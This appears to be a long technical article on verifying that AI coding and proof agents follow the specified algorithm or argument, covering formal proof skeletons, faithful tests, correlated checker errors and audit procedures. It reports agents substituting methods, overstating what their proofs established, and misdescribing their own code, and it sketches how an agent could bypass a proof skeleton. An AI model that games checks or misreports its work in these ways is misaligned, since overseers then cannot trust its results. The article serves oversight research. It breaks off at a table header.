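The judge lowered Gemini-3 Flash's success rate in Dafny from 55.8% to 40.3%, and GPT-5.3 Codex's in Lean from 23.4% to 11.7%. It rejected programs that cheated, for example by assuming a contradiction, from which anything follows, as well as programs that substituted a method, so these drops don't measure substitution alone. Zhao and colleagues do not say how many rejections had each cause, or how often the judge was wrong. In one substitution they describe, a program for Union-Find, which keeps track of which items belong to the same group, left out path compression, the step that shortens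 later searches. These models sometimes proved a simpler algorithm even though they had a description of the intended one, whereas the agents in Vero were free to choose an algorithm.

SPARK's proof tool breaks the question of whether a program is correct into proof obligations, individual statements that automatic solvers try to prove. In Philipp's project, the solvers and, in a few cases, an interactive prover proved all 49,280 of them. For most of the software, including every network protocol, "proven" means only that the program cannot fail while running, for instance by reading outside a list or exceeding the largest representable number. A program that meets this standard can still compute the wrong result by the wrong method.

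The SSH program did so. SSH is a protocol for secure connections, and its standard defines each encryption key as the hash of four pieces of data joined in a given order. The agent swapped two of the pieces. The specification did not include the order, so no obligation covered it, and every obligation was discharged. The initial exchange with another SSH program, OpenSSH, appeared to work, but the two programs could not read each other's first encrypted message. In another module, the agent used a constant value for a setting that should vary with the size of the key. The module passed the official tests for the smallest size, and only the test data for larger sizes exposed the error. An outside check could detect both errors because the result was wrong as well as the method. It would not have detected a different method that computed the right key.

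For a few modules, the obligations did establish that the program computes the intended function. Philipp reports that one of these modules, a hash map (a structure that stores values under names), was proven correct against an abstract map. The program uses open addressing, a way to find a free slot when two names are assigned the same one. An abstract map has no slots, so a hash map that resolved these conflicts differently could satisfy the same specification.

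### Proving that a program refines an algorithm

The person can make a proof cover the method by writing the algorithm into the specification. A program refines an abstract algorithm if each run of the program matches a run of the algorithm step for step, at a chosen level of detail. For bottom-up merge sort, let pass(L, w) be the list obtained from L by merging neighbouring blocks of w items. The abstract algorithm starts with the pair (L, 1), repeatedly replaces (L, w) with (pass(L, w), 2w), and returns L once w is at least the length of the list.

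The proof for `sort.py` has three parts:

- Lines 2–4 set `src` to the input and `width` to 1, which is the abstract algorithm's starting pair.
- If `src` and `width` match the abstract pair before the body of the outer loop runs, they match the next pair afterwards. This is most of the work, because it needs an invariant for each inner loop. For example, `out` must always hold the merged version of the blocks processed so far.
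- The program and the abstract algorithm stop under the same condition and return the same list.

By induction, the program passes through the right lists on every input, whereas a debugger can confirm this only for the inputs that somebody tries. The proof doesn't assume that the abstract algorithm sorts correctly, which is a separate theorem.

However, this abstract algorithm, like the list of intermediate states, still allows a program that calls `sorted` on each block. To exclude such a program, the person has to describe each comparison in the merge. In many proof tools, theorems are about a function's inputs and outputs, so the program must also output its sequence of comparisons. In SPARK, ghost code can record this sequence without slowing the finished program, because ghost code exists only for the proof. A reviewer would still have to check that the ghost code records the comparisons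 the program actually makes.

Whether such a proof is worth the effort depends on the stakes. Philipp estimates that one encryption module took about six hours of human supervision, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer. But this is one estimate for one module, and the proof covered only run-time failures. For a sorting function, the comparison log and a careful reading of 21 lines are probably enough.

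### Who writes the tests

Agents can write discriminating tests as well as programs, but letting one agent write both is risky. Philipp notes that the agent can base both on the same wrong assumption. For example, an agent that believed a library call was a fair implementation of bottom-up merge sort might run its program on the sorted list, observe 1,023 comparisons and write a test that expects 1,023.

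Zhong and colleagues measured how well agents turn written requirements into checks. In each of 291 tasks, an agent receives one requirement from a real Python project, the project's code and an implementation of the requirement. The agent must write test inputs and checks that work for any implementation. Zhong and colleagues then run the checks on the original program, on a version that breaks the requirement and on valid versions that differ in ways the requirement allows. The checks count as faithful if they reject the faulty version and accept all the others.

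| Model | Rejected the faulty version | Rejected a valid version | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |

No agent wrote faithful checks for more than 63% of the tasks. The true rates may be lower, because checks that judged these few versions of a program correctly could still misjudge others. The tasks were hard by design, since every faulty version had passed the project's own tests. Only 34 of the 291 requirements concerned a program's internal calls or their order, so the figures describe faithful checks in general rather than tests of a program's method.

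At most 33–42% of each agent's failures came from having too few test inputs. More often the checks themselves were wrong, and many enforced conditions that were not in the requirement. A comparable mistake on the sorting task would be to require 5,120 comparisons for the sorted list, which would reject programs that make the permitted check before each merge.

Zhong and colleagues also repeated 100 of the tasks with the faulty version as the example, after telling the agents to follow the requirement and not the code. The share of faithful checks fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 rejected the faulty version in 33 tasks, down from 66, and the original program in 31, up from 4. It usually changed its checks when they failed on the example. GPT-5.6 Sol usually treated the example as faulty and still rejected the faulty version in 78 tasks, but it also rejected the original program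 in 29, up from 4, because its checks were too strict.

Whoever writes the tests should therefore work from the written specification and should not have seen the delivered program. Another agent can write them, provided that somebody checks them on programs whose algorithms are known. For the sorting task, a handful of short programs is enough. The tests should accept plain bottom-up merge sort and the version that checks before each merge. They should reject top-down merge sort, insertion sort, the hybrid, a call to `sorted`, and a call to `sorted` padded with 4,097 comparisons. Tests that misclassify any of these provide little evidence about the agent's program.

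## Comparing a formal proof with the specified argument

A person can make a program's proof of correctness cover the algorithm by writing the algorithm into the specification. For a theorem, the equivalent is a proof skeleton. The person writes the intermediate statements of the specified argument in Lean, puts "sorry" where each proof should go, and lets the agent replace only those placeholders. This is a skeleton for the corrected proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1:

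```lean
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have factor : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by sorry
  have square : 0 ≤ (x - 1)^2 := by sorry
  have linear : 0 ≤ x + 1 := by sorry
  have result : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by sorry
  exact result
```

Each line that begins with `have` names an intermediate statement, and the last line finishes the proof by citing `result`. Every named statement has a proof if the skeleton is intact, no `sorry` remains, and Lean accepts the file with only its standard axioms.

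This is enough to expose a false step. If the person had built the skeleton from the original, faulty argument, with (x − 1)(x + 1)² in the line called `factor`, no agent could have filled that gap. The chatbot could correct the error because it received the argument as ordinary text.

But the skeleton doesn't show that any step uses the ones before it. An agent could fill `result` with `nlinarith`, an automated tactic that multiplies known inequalities together and looks for a combination that gives the goal. It can succeed with `square` and `linear` alone, and `factor` would then play no part in the proof. The agent could also ignore all three statements and find the curve's lowest points by calculus. The person can prevent both by writing the ending too:

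```lean
  rw [factor]
  exact mul_nonneg square linear
```

The first line replaces the polynomial with the product, and the second derives the inequality from the signs of the two factors. The proof now depends on all three statements, although the agent still chooses how to prove each one.

An agent that can edit the skeleton could add its own proof and turn the skeleton's remaining steps into a comment, which Lean ignores but a simple text search would still find. It is safer to keep the skeleton in a file the agent can't change and have the agent prove each gap as a separate lemma in another file.

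### Three proofs of one proposition

*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* introduces Pistis, a system that applies this idea to Euclid's *Elements*. The main example is Proposition 6 of Book I, which states that if the angles at B and C in triangle ABC are equal, the sides opposite them, AC and AB, are equal too.

Euclid argues by contradiction. If the sides differ, one is longer, say AB. He marks a point D on AB such that DB = AC, which Proposition 3 allows, and joins D to C. Triangles DBC and ACB have two pairs of equal sides with equal angles between them, so by Proposition 4 they are equal. But DBC is only part of ACB, so the two cannot be equal.

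The researchers compare three Lean proofs of this proposition, all of which Lean accepts:

- **Unfaithful.** The proof lays a mirror image of the triangle over the original, with B and C exchanged. The two match, so AB = AC. This takes a few lines and involves neither the point D nor a contradiction.
- **Partly faithful.** This version comes from LeanEuclid, an earlier formalisation of Book I. It has the general shape of Euclid's argument but proves the cases AB > AC and AC > AB separately, where Euclid treats only one. Some of his sentences have no counterpart. An automated tactic called `euclid_finish` covers several others at once, and may reach their conclusion by a different route.
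- **Faithful.** Each of Euclid's sentences has its own named step. Where he writes "Let AB be greater", the proof also shows that the other case follows by exchanging B and C, which he leaves unstated.

### Five conditions for a faithful proof

To define "faithful", the researchers divide the written proof into pieces and connect each piece to a Lean statement. A proof must then meet five conditions:

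| Condition | Requirement | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The pieces, joined in order, reproduce the whole written proof | A program |
| Atomicity | Each piece makes a single assertion, with any assumptions marked | A human expert |
| Atomic faithfulness | The Lean version of each assertion and assumption means what the text says | A human expert |
| Order | The Lean statements follow the order of the text | A program |
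| Citation | Every proposition the text cites appears in the Lean proof before the step that cites it | A program |

Lean separately checks that the finished proof is valid. A language model can replace the human expert, but the researchers warn that this may lower the quality of the proofs.

This division of labour makes the human's task much easier, because the expert compares one sentence with one formal statement rather than a whole written argument with a whole Lean proof. For example, the expert compares "For if AB is unequal to AC then one of them is greater" with a Lean line that assumes |AB| ≠ |AC| and asserts that |AB| > |AC| or |AC| > |AB|.

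Pistis builds the proof in two stages. In the map stage, an agent splits the text and writes a Lean statement for each piece, leaving the proofs as "sorry". A program confirms that the pieces match the source character for character. The expert sends back any piece that is wrong, and the agent revises it until the expert approves. The system then saves the skeleton where the agent can't overwrite it.

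In the fill stage, the agent proves the statements in order. It first gives an automated solver 30 seconds to prove each one. If the solver fails, the agent proposes smaller lemmas, and a program checks that they would be enough to prove the statement and that their assumptions are available at that point in the proof. The agent then tries to prove each lemma the same way.

Euclid calls the equality of triangles DBC and ACB absurd, and the agent's lemma for that sentence used areas. The areas of ADC and DBC add up to the area of ACB, and ADC has a positive area, so DBC and ACB can't be equal.

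The software enforces these rules rather than relying on the agent to remember them. The agent can compile code only through a tool that runs the checks and compares the skeleton with the saved copy. It can't write the proof of a later step until the earlier ones have passed. If an expert corrects a mistake in the skeleton, the agent needs to redo only the corrected step and those after it, because each step can use only what comes before it.

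### How the conditions can still fail

The researchers state that a proof must meet all five conditions to be faithful, but that it can meet them all and still depart from the author's intention. They also consider perfect faithfulness impossible, because a formal proof has to include steps that the text omits.

Proposition 6 shows how large the departure could be. Most of Euclid's proof assumes that AB and AC differ. Inside the first gap, an agent could use the mirror image to prove that AB = AC, which contradicts this assumption. It could then prove every later statement from the contradiction. To satisfy the citation condition, it would also have to apply Propositions 3 and 4 at the right places, but the proof wouldn't have to use their results. The finished file would contain all of Euclid's sentences in order, but its proof would depend on the mirror-image argument instead of Euclid's.

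The researchers report no such case, and an agent that is just trying to prove the next small step has little reason to do this. But the weakness affects the skeleton of any proof by contradiction, since the intermediate statements all rest on an assumption that the agent may be able to refute by other means. A person can block this particular route by forbidding the agent's lemmas from using the axiom that allows one triangle to be laid over another. Checking with `#print axioms` wouldn't work, because Euclid's proof of Proposition 4 also lays one triangle over another, so the axiom would be listed anyway. The check has to cover what each new lemma cites directly.

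### Results on the *Elements*

With Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent's model, Pistis produced proofs of 92 propositions: all 48 in Book I, all 14 in Book II and 30 of the 37 in Book III. The other seven in Book III need concepts that the underlying formal geometry lacks, such as the length of an arc.

To test whether the proofs follow Euclid, the researchers recruited 14 people who knew Lean and geometry and had no part in the project. The reviewers saw Euclid's text beside two anonymous Lean proofs, one from Pistis and one from LeanEuclid, for 30 randomly chosen propositions from Book I. The researchers had removed the quotations from Euclid that Pistis attaches to each step, since these would have revealed which proof was from Pistis. Reviewers scored how well each proof followed the textbook's steps on a scale from 0 to 5. Across 127 completed reviews, Pistis averaged 4.52 and LeanEuclid averaged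 3.68. Reviewers chose the Pistis proof as the better representation of the textbook 73.2% of the time.

This is good evidence that the method improves on LeanEuclid, but it doesn't give an error rate. The average can be high even if a few proofs take a different route, and the reviewers saw nothing from Books II and III. Proofs with one named step per sentence also look faithful, so a reviewer would have to inspect the lemmas behind the steps to notice a bypass like the one through contradiction.

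A separate experiment tested the fill stage on 15 propositions, with three attempts at each. The full procedure succeeded in all 45 attempts. The same model with the same skeletons, but without the special tools and the rules for breaking up steps, proved only six of the 15 propositions, and 29 of its attempts timed out after 12 hours. It usually tried to prove everything at once. Small steps therefore made the proofs easier to find as well as easier to compare with the text. They also made rechecking faster. Lean compiled all of Book I in 13.3 minutes, whereas LeanEuclid's version took more than seven hours, and seven of its proofs didn't finish within an hour.

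### What the skeletons revealed about Euclid

The researchers counted 52 gaps in the three books. A program found 33 of them by using six automated tactics to try to prove each of the 311 assumptions that sentences rely on. An assumption should already be available when the text uses it, so if all six tactics fail, the text has probably skipped something.

Another 17 are gaps in the reasoning, all in Book III. Proposition 35 of that book concerns two chords of a circle that cross. Euclid proves the case where both pass through the centre and the case where neither does, but omits the case where only one does, which the Lean proof had to add.

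The remaining two are citation mistakes in the English edition. The proof of Proposition 1 of Book III bisects a straight line but cites Proposition 9 of Book I, which bisects an angle, instead of Proposition 10. Ordinary proof automation would have hidden this error, because it needs no citation to bisect a line.

These findings don't show that 52 of Euclid's steps are false. The researchers acknowledge that deciding which omissions are large enough to count as gaps is subjective. They call a step false only when they have a formal proof that it is. For example, an AI-written proof of Proposition 5 of Book I claimed that a certain angle was a right angle, and Lean accepted a proof that it isn't.

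### Why a judge of whole proofs is harder to trust

Pistis has only been tried on Euclid, whose proofs are short and whose sentences mostly make one assertion each. Preparing a skeleton takes much more work in research mathematics. An easier option is to give a model judge the written argument and the finished Lean proof and ask whether they match.

Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) considered this comparison in *AIPROVER*, for an agent that formalises research-level theorems. They list four properties of a good formalisation: Lean accepts it, it leaves nothing unproved, and it has both statement fidelity and argument fidelity. Lean checks the first two, and their definition assigns the other two to a judge. However, they don't score argument fidelity. They say that no reliable check exists yet and that model judges are far less reliable on proofs than on theorem statements.

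In training, the agent earns a higher reward if Lean accepts the file, if the proof is complete, and if Lean can prove that the agent's theorem and a reference theorem imply each other. The only part of the reward that concerns the proof's form compares its length with that of the reference proof, because a much shorter proof probably relies on heavy automation. A correct proof half as long as the reference loses about 0.05 of a maximum reward of 1. Length is weak evidence of which argument a proof uses, since two proofs of equal length can have nothing in common.

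For the final evaluation on 771 theorems, Jana and colleagues used model judges, but only to check the statements. Two judges each compared the statement with the source in two ways, and all four verdicts had to be positive. In four attempts, Claude Code with Opus 5 produced at least one file that Lean accepted for 92.2% of the theorems, but a complete proof of the right theorem for only 41.9%. With AIProver as a helper, the figures were 100% and 79.8%. The second figure in each pair measures statement fidelity and completeness, so the evaluation would not show whether some of those proofs use a different argument from the source.

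### Changing the source and watching the output

Another way to test whether a translation depends on the argument it was given is to change one detail of the written proof, run the translator again, and see whether the Lean proof changes with it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (Gui, Yang and Shi, 2026) did this with 2,637 single edits to competition and textbook problems.

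Some edits changed a number, others reversed a symbol such as ≤ or +, and others removed the reason for a step but kept its conclusion. For example, if a proof derives 2x = 14 from 2x + 3 = 17, the edited version might say 2x = 16. A faithful translation would contain 2x = 16, which Lean would normally reject, while a model that silently repaired the text would write 2x = 14.

A model judge looked for the edited detail in each output and recorded whether it had the new value, the original value or neither. The judge had to quote the relevant Lean code, and a program confirmed that the quotation was real. When one of the researchers checked 150 of the judge's labels by hand, only two looked wrong. These are the results for four of the seven models on 241 proofs with one changed number:

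| Model | New value | Original value | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 70 | 168 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 10 | 110 | 121 |
| ProofBridge | 56 | 86 | 99 |
| ProofFlow | 63 | 130 | 48 |

ProofBridge and ProofFlow, which are built to translate proofs, followed the edits more often than the other models did. Both still restored the original value in most of the outputs that contained either the original or the edited value. In one case, the edited proof rewrote 4 as 5², but ProofBridge wrote 2².

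Some outputs in the "neither" column are empty or broken, but in many the model closed the whole proof with an automated tactic or took a different route, so the step never appeared. In one problem, where the edit changed 49 to 48, one model's entire proof was `by norm_num`, a tactic that does arithmetic. The study leaves such outputs out of its main rates because they neither follow nor reverse the edit. But for someone who specified the argument, a proof that skips it is also a departure.

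Models followed edits to the theorem statement much more often than edits to the proof. Excluding outputs with neither value, ProofBridge kept 78.6% of the changed numbers in statements and 39.4% in proofs. Gui and colleagues suggest that the models write whatever proof fits the statement and treat the written proof as a hint. The chatbot's two short proofs showed the same pattern, but this comparison is much better controlled because the researchers changed only one detail at a time.

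The results do not show how often a model abandons a correct argument. Most of the edits made the proof wrong, and the prompt asked for Lean code that compiles, so the models often couldn't both follow the proof and meet that requirement. A model that corrects 5² to 2² may still follow the rest of the argument. A model can also appear to follow the argument by copying a changed number into one line, yet prove the theorem by another route. None of the seven models was a coding agent that could test its work and report a problem, and four were specialised provers with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

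When reasons were deleted from proofs of the competition problems, the models supplied a proof of the unsupported claim in 57% to 86% of the outputs where the judge could find that claim. Gui and colleagues count this as unfaithful because it hides a gap in the written proof. That is the right standard for someone checking the text, but someone who wants a finished formal proof would expect the agent to fill the gap and would only want to be told that it had.

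In the same study, a second judge compared each whole Lean proof with the written one and decided whether they followed the same logical steps. One of the researchers agreed with 90 of 100 of its verdicts, compared with 94 of 100 for the judge of theorem statements. That is a much smaller difference than Jana and colleagues describe, but these proofs are short. In the AIProver evaluation, the median written proof has 708 words.

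The judge's instructions matter more here than its accuracy, because under them an automated tactic such as `nlinarith` counts as the same step as the principle it replaces, for example the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A judge that applies this rule perfectly can still accept a proof in which the tactic reached the result without using that principle. Anyone who uses a judge to compare arguments therefore has to decide in advance how much of the argument automation may replace.

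A person can test their own agent the same way, by giving it a few arguments with known errors. If it returns a valid proof for each without mentioning the error, the lack of a reported error in a real argument means little. If it reports every error, that is encouraging evidence about the agent, but its proof for the real argument still needs its own check.

### A skeleton for the trace theorem

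This skeleton expresses the earlier specification for the trace theorem in Lean:

```lean
import Mathlib
open Matrix

theorem trace_sq_nonneg {n : ℕ} (A : Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n) ℝ)
    (hA : Aᵀ = A) : 0 ≤ (A * A).trace := by
  obtain ⟨Q, d, hQ, hdiag⟩ :
      ∃ (Q : Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n) ℝ) (d : Fin n → ℝ),
        Qᵀ * Q = 1 ∧ A = Q * diagonal d * Qᵀ := by sorry
  have A_sq : A * A = Q * diagonal (fun i => d i ^ 2) * Qᵀ := by sorry
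  have trace_eq : (Q * diagonal (fun i => d i ^ 2) * Qᵀ).trace
      = ∑ i, d i ^ 2 := by sorry
  rw [A_sq, trace_eq]
  exact Finset.sum_nonneg (fun i _ => sq_nonneg (d i))
```

The command `obtain` introduces the matrix Q of eigenvectors, the list d of eigenvalues, and the equation from the written proof that expresses A in terms of them. The agent can fill this gap by citing the diagonalisation theorem in Lean's library. The statement `A_sq` gives the corresponding formula for A², and `trace_eq` removes the change of basis. The last two lines, written by the person, show that the trace is a sum of squares.

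The chatbot's calculation with the entries of A can't replace this argument. To prove `A_sq`, the agent has to use that A equals Q times the diagonal matrix times Qᵀ, because the equation is false for most other choices of Q and d. The end of the proof uses `A_sq`, so the inequality depends on the diagonalisation.

A slightly looser skeleton would lose this. Suppose the person had summarised the argument as "the trace of A² is a sum of n squares" and replaced the three gaps with one:

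```lean
  obtain ⟨d, hd⟩ :
      ∃ d : Fin n → ℝ, (A * A).trace = ∑ i, d i ^ 2 := by sorry
  rw [hd]
  exact Finset.sum_nonneg (fun i _ => sq_nonneg (d i))
```

The person has eigenvalues in mind, but any numbers whose squares add up to the trace of A² satisfy the statement. An agent could use the chatbot's calculation to show that this trace isn't negative, take its square root as the first number, and set the others to zero. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the trace of A² is 10, so the numbers would be √10 and 0 instead of the eigenvalues 3 and −1. The proof would then end exactly as prescribed, but the agent would already have proved the theorem while filling the gap, without using eigenvalues.

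Even the stricter skeleton leaves some choices to the agent. It could prove `trace_eq` by multiplying out the entries of Q instead of citing the general theorem that a change of basis preserves the trace. This doesn't matter if the person only cares that the proof diagonalises A. If they want the proof to use the general theorem, they can name it in the skeleton, as the ending for the cubic names `mul_nonneg`, or require the agent's lemma to cite it and check the compiled proof for the citation.

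## Independent re-checking

A proof skeleton, a test suite and a judge's prompt all depend on how somebody read the instruction. If their author misread it in the same way as the agent, they will accept the agent's work. The value of another check therefore depends on what the checker shares with the agent:

| Shared with the agent | What can go wrong | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Both overlook the same kinds of fault | Use a model from another provider, or a person |
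| Context | The checker believes the agent's account of its own work | Supply only the specification and the artefact |
| Reading of the instruction | Both accept a method that the person didn't mean | Have the person write down the required steps |
| Tests | The tests repeat an assumption made in the program | Write the tests before seeing the program |
| Tools | A fault in the tool affects both the work and the check | Use a tool that works on a different principle |

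The interpretation of the instruction is the hardest part of a check to make independent, because every checker starts from the same words. For example, a person might forbid library sorts, and the agent might still merge its blocks with `heapq.merge`, a Python library function that merges sorted lists, because it takes the ban to cover only functions that sort. Two other models might read the ban the same way and approve the program. If the person wanted the agent to write the merging itself, all three are wrong, and their agreement is not evidence of what the person meant. The specification for the sorting task avoids this by naming `heapq.merge` among the forbidden calls.

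Shared errors also make a second checker less useful against ordinary oversights. If two checkers each miss 10% of method substitutions, the share that both miss is 1% when their misses are independent and 10% when they always miss the same ones. In general, this share is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is each checker's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, it is 5.5%.

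### Separately written programs that fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities wrote a missile-defence program from one specification, without communicating. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before it was run on a million random inputs. The versions were individually very reliable, but several failed together on the same input far more often than independence would predict.

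*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 cases. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

Most of the shared failures had one cause. Part of the specification requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct calculation finds the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs calculated the circle through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. This error appeared in programs from different agents and in all three languages, so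 comparing two of them could easily have shown perfect agreement.

Ron and colleagues still recommend majority voting, because single programs failed 387 times on average and groups of three failed 131 times. But one bad program caused more than half of the individual failures, and any two sound programs can outvote it. Voting couldn't help when two of the three programs shared a fault. About a third of the groups failed on at least one input, and these groups averaged about 416 failures each.

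Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same pattern on 224 programming problems with 12 models. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Telling the model to reason step by step or to find an unconventional solution made almost no difference, so changing the prompt is a poor substitute for using a different model.

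Different models also share errors outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices would match a third of the time. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had developed them. When one model marked the answers of others, it overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones.

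*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasting errors on 568 questions and found pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from an earlier study, so the comparison is loose. A surprising event also makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, whether or not they reason alike.

None of these researchers measured how often two models miss the same method substitution. Many of the models were also older or smaller than the ones people use as checkers in late 2026. The results are a reason to doubt that two models' approvals are independent, but they don't give a value of ρ for the formula.

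### Auditing against a frozen target

The audit procedure of Eigner and colleagues addresses shared misreadings. In their account, a reliable tool ensures that the verdict is correct for the artefact, but not that the artefact matches the claim. Agreement between tools can increase confidence in the verdict if the tools work on different principles. It is not evidence that the artefact matches the claim, because whoever wrote the tools' inputs may have misread the claim each time.

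The audit starts from a frozen target, which is a written statement of what the auditor must check. Nobody may change it once checking begins. It records the author's exact words, the claim's objects, hypotheses and conclusion, and whether the proof must follow the author's argument. If a phrase is ambiguous, the target lists every reading, and the auditor may not pick the one easiest to verify.

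Ten kinds of change then require a person's approval. They include replacing the statement with an easier one, repairing the author's argument without saying so, loosening a test, and reporting "verified" when the code has only compiled. The auditor sees only the target, the source text and the finished artefacts, so the agent's explanations can't influence the result.

The audit has nine steps. This is how they might go for the chatbot's proof that the trace of A² is never negative:

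| Step | What the auditor might record |
|---|---|
| 1. Take the frozen target | The trace of A² is nonnegative for every real symmetric matrix A, by diagonalising A |
| 2. Extract the claims again from the source | A = QDQᵀ; the trace of A² is the sum of the squared eigenvalues; this sum is nonnegative |
| 3. Map each claim to the artefact that checks it | The Lean theorem covers the final inequality, but nothing covers the diagonalisation or the eigenvalue formula |
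| 4. Run the mechanical checks | No "sorry", and only the standard axioms |
| 5. Read the artefact back literally in plain language | "The trace is the sum of all products aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ. Since aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ, each product is a square." |
| 6. Change one hypothesis, constant or data item at a time and run the check again | Without the assumption that A is symmetric, the proof fails, as it should |
| 7. Compare the new map with the one the agent made earlier | The agent's map says that the Lean file covers the whole written proof |
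| 8. Log every deviation | The proof doesn't diagonalise A, and the agent's map overstates what Lean checked |
| 9. Propose a verdict for each claim | Proof changed |

The literal reading in step 5 exposes this substitution, since the sentence doesn't mention eigenvectors. Eigner and colleagues treat such a reading only as a signal, because it can be wrong. An auditor who knows the expected argument may also read it into the proof. It would be safer for someone who has seen only the Lean file to do the reading.

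Step 6 is better at exposing a check that covers too little. Suppose the claim is that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n, and a program tries only n = 3, 4 and 5, where the values are 24, 60 and 120. If the auditor changes 6 to 12, the program still reports success, although the new claim is false at n = 2, where the value is 6. The program therefore can't have established the general claim.

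For the trace theorem, step 6 would miss the substitution. The written proof and the chatbot's proof both need A to be symmetric, so removing that assumption breaks both. To test which method the chatbot's proof uses, the auditor would have to make the diagonalisation theorem unavailable. The chatbot's proof would still compile, which would show that it doesn't use the theorem.

Eigner and colleagues allow five verdicts. If several apply to a claim, the auditor gives the one nearest the top of this table:

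| Verdict | Meaning | Example for the trace theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Statement changed | The artefact establishes something else | The Lean theorem covers only 2 × 2 matrices |
| Undecided | The auditor can't establish whether the artefact matches the claim | The text doesn't say whether the entries of A are real |
| Not proven | A faithful attempt failed, and the auditor lists the gaps | The proof diagonalises A but leaves a "sorry" in a later step |
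| Proof changed | The claim holds, but by a different argument | The chatbot's proof |
| Faithful | The checks found no difference from the claim | The completed proof skeleton |

The order suits a reader who mainly wants to know whether the claim is true. A reader who specified the argument also needs the log of deviations, because a file that changes both the statement and the argument receives only the verdict "statement changed". The reliability of a "faithful" verdict depends on how thorough the checks were.

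A person decides at four points. Before the run, they state the claims, the conditions for accepting them, and any interpretation the agent must not choose for itself. After the tools finish, they review the interpretations the agent did choose. After the audit, they decide for each deviation whether to ask for another attempt, accept the deviation with a label, approve a new version of the target, or stop. At the end, they accept or reject the verdicts. If the agent substituted a method without disclosing it, the person would learn of this after the audit, provided the auditor noticed.

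### A demonstration on two claims

Eigner and colleagues tried the tool stage of their framework in October 2026 on two short claims. One was that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. The other was that the largest value of xe⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, about 0.3679, so the second claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. The agent, Claude Opus 5.5, noticed the ambiguity before any tool ran and checked both readings. It wrote separate code for the Wolfram Language, MATLAB and Lean, working each time from the frozen claims:

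| Claim | Wolfram Language | MATLAB | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 divides n³ − n | Confirmed | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| The maximum is exactly 0.37 | Refuted | Inconclusive | Refuted |
| The maximum is 0.37 after rounding | Confirmed | Inconclusive | Confirmed |

MATLAB found the right point, x = 1, but couldn't prove that the function is never larger elsewhere. A person would still have to say which reading the author meant.

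The three confirmations in the first row used different methods. The Wolfram Language applied its built-in decision procedures, the MATLAB code checked the six possible remainders when n is divided by 6, and the Lean proof used induction. If the author had asked for the usual short argument, that n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1) is a product of three consecutive numbers, all three tools would have confirmed the claim without using that argument.

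This run shows how the tools work together but doesn't evaluate the framework. Eigner and colleagues didn't run the nine-step audit on the example. They also haven't measured how often the audit finds deviations, how much human time it takes, or whether a careful reader would find as much without it. One model wrote all the tools' inputs and the literal readings, so it could have misread a claim the same way three times. Eigner and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on a sample with another model or a human reviewer.

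### Why reproducing a result is not enough

Rerunning the delivered code on a clean machine can show that the reported result didn't come from a leftover file, an edited output or another version of the program. But if the agent replaced the specified method with another, the rerun will repeat the substitution. For example, a function that calls `sorted` instead of implementing the specified sorting algorithm will do so on every machine, and a hard-coded number will come out the same every time.

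Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, measured the difference between reading code and running it. They checked research reports that agents had written about their own experiments against the accompanying code. They were therefore checking for the method each report described, which a person may not have specified.

The researchers began with 188 code repositories from an automated research system called AutoSOTA and excluded 92 as impossible to verify. Data or trained models were unavailable for 79, code for ten and a report for three. To establish the right answers for the other 96, the researchers had three Claude models look for discrepancies, and three researchers verified each one. They also inspected the repositories in which the models had found nothing. They then examined the records of agents' attempts to reproduce the results, and repeated some failed attempts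 themselves.

The code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 repositories, but eight of these contained a discrepancy between the report and the code. In one, the report credited an improvement to one technique while the code implemented another. The researchers also counted cases in which test answers had leaked into training, so not every discrepancy was a method substitution. Still, nearly a quarter of the successful reproductions would have misled readers about how the agent got its numbers.

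Shen and colleagues built an auditing system called ReAgent, which matches each claim in the report with the code and then runs the experiments. It may correct file paths and similar details but not the method. They compared it with Codex and with an existing audit that only reads the code, using GPT-5.4 for all three. The percentages they report correspond to these counts:

| System | Repositories with discrepancies that it flagged | Other repositories that it flagged | Correct decisions about reproduction |
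|---|---|---|---|
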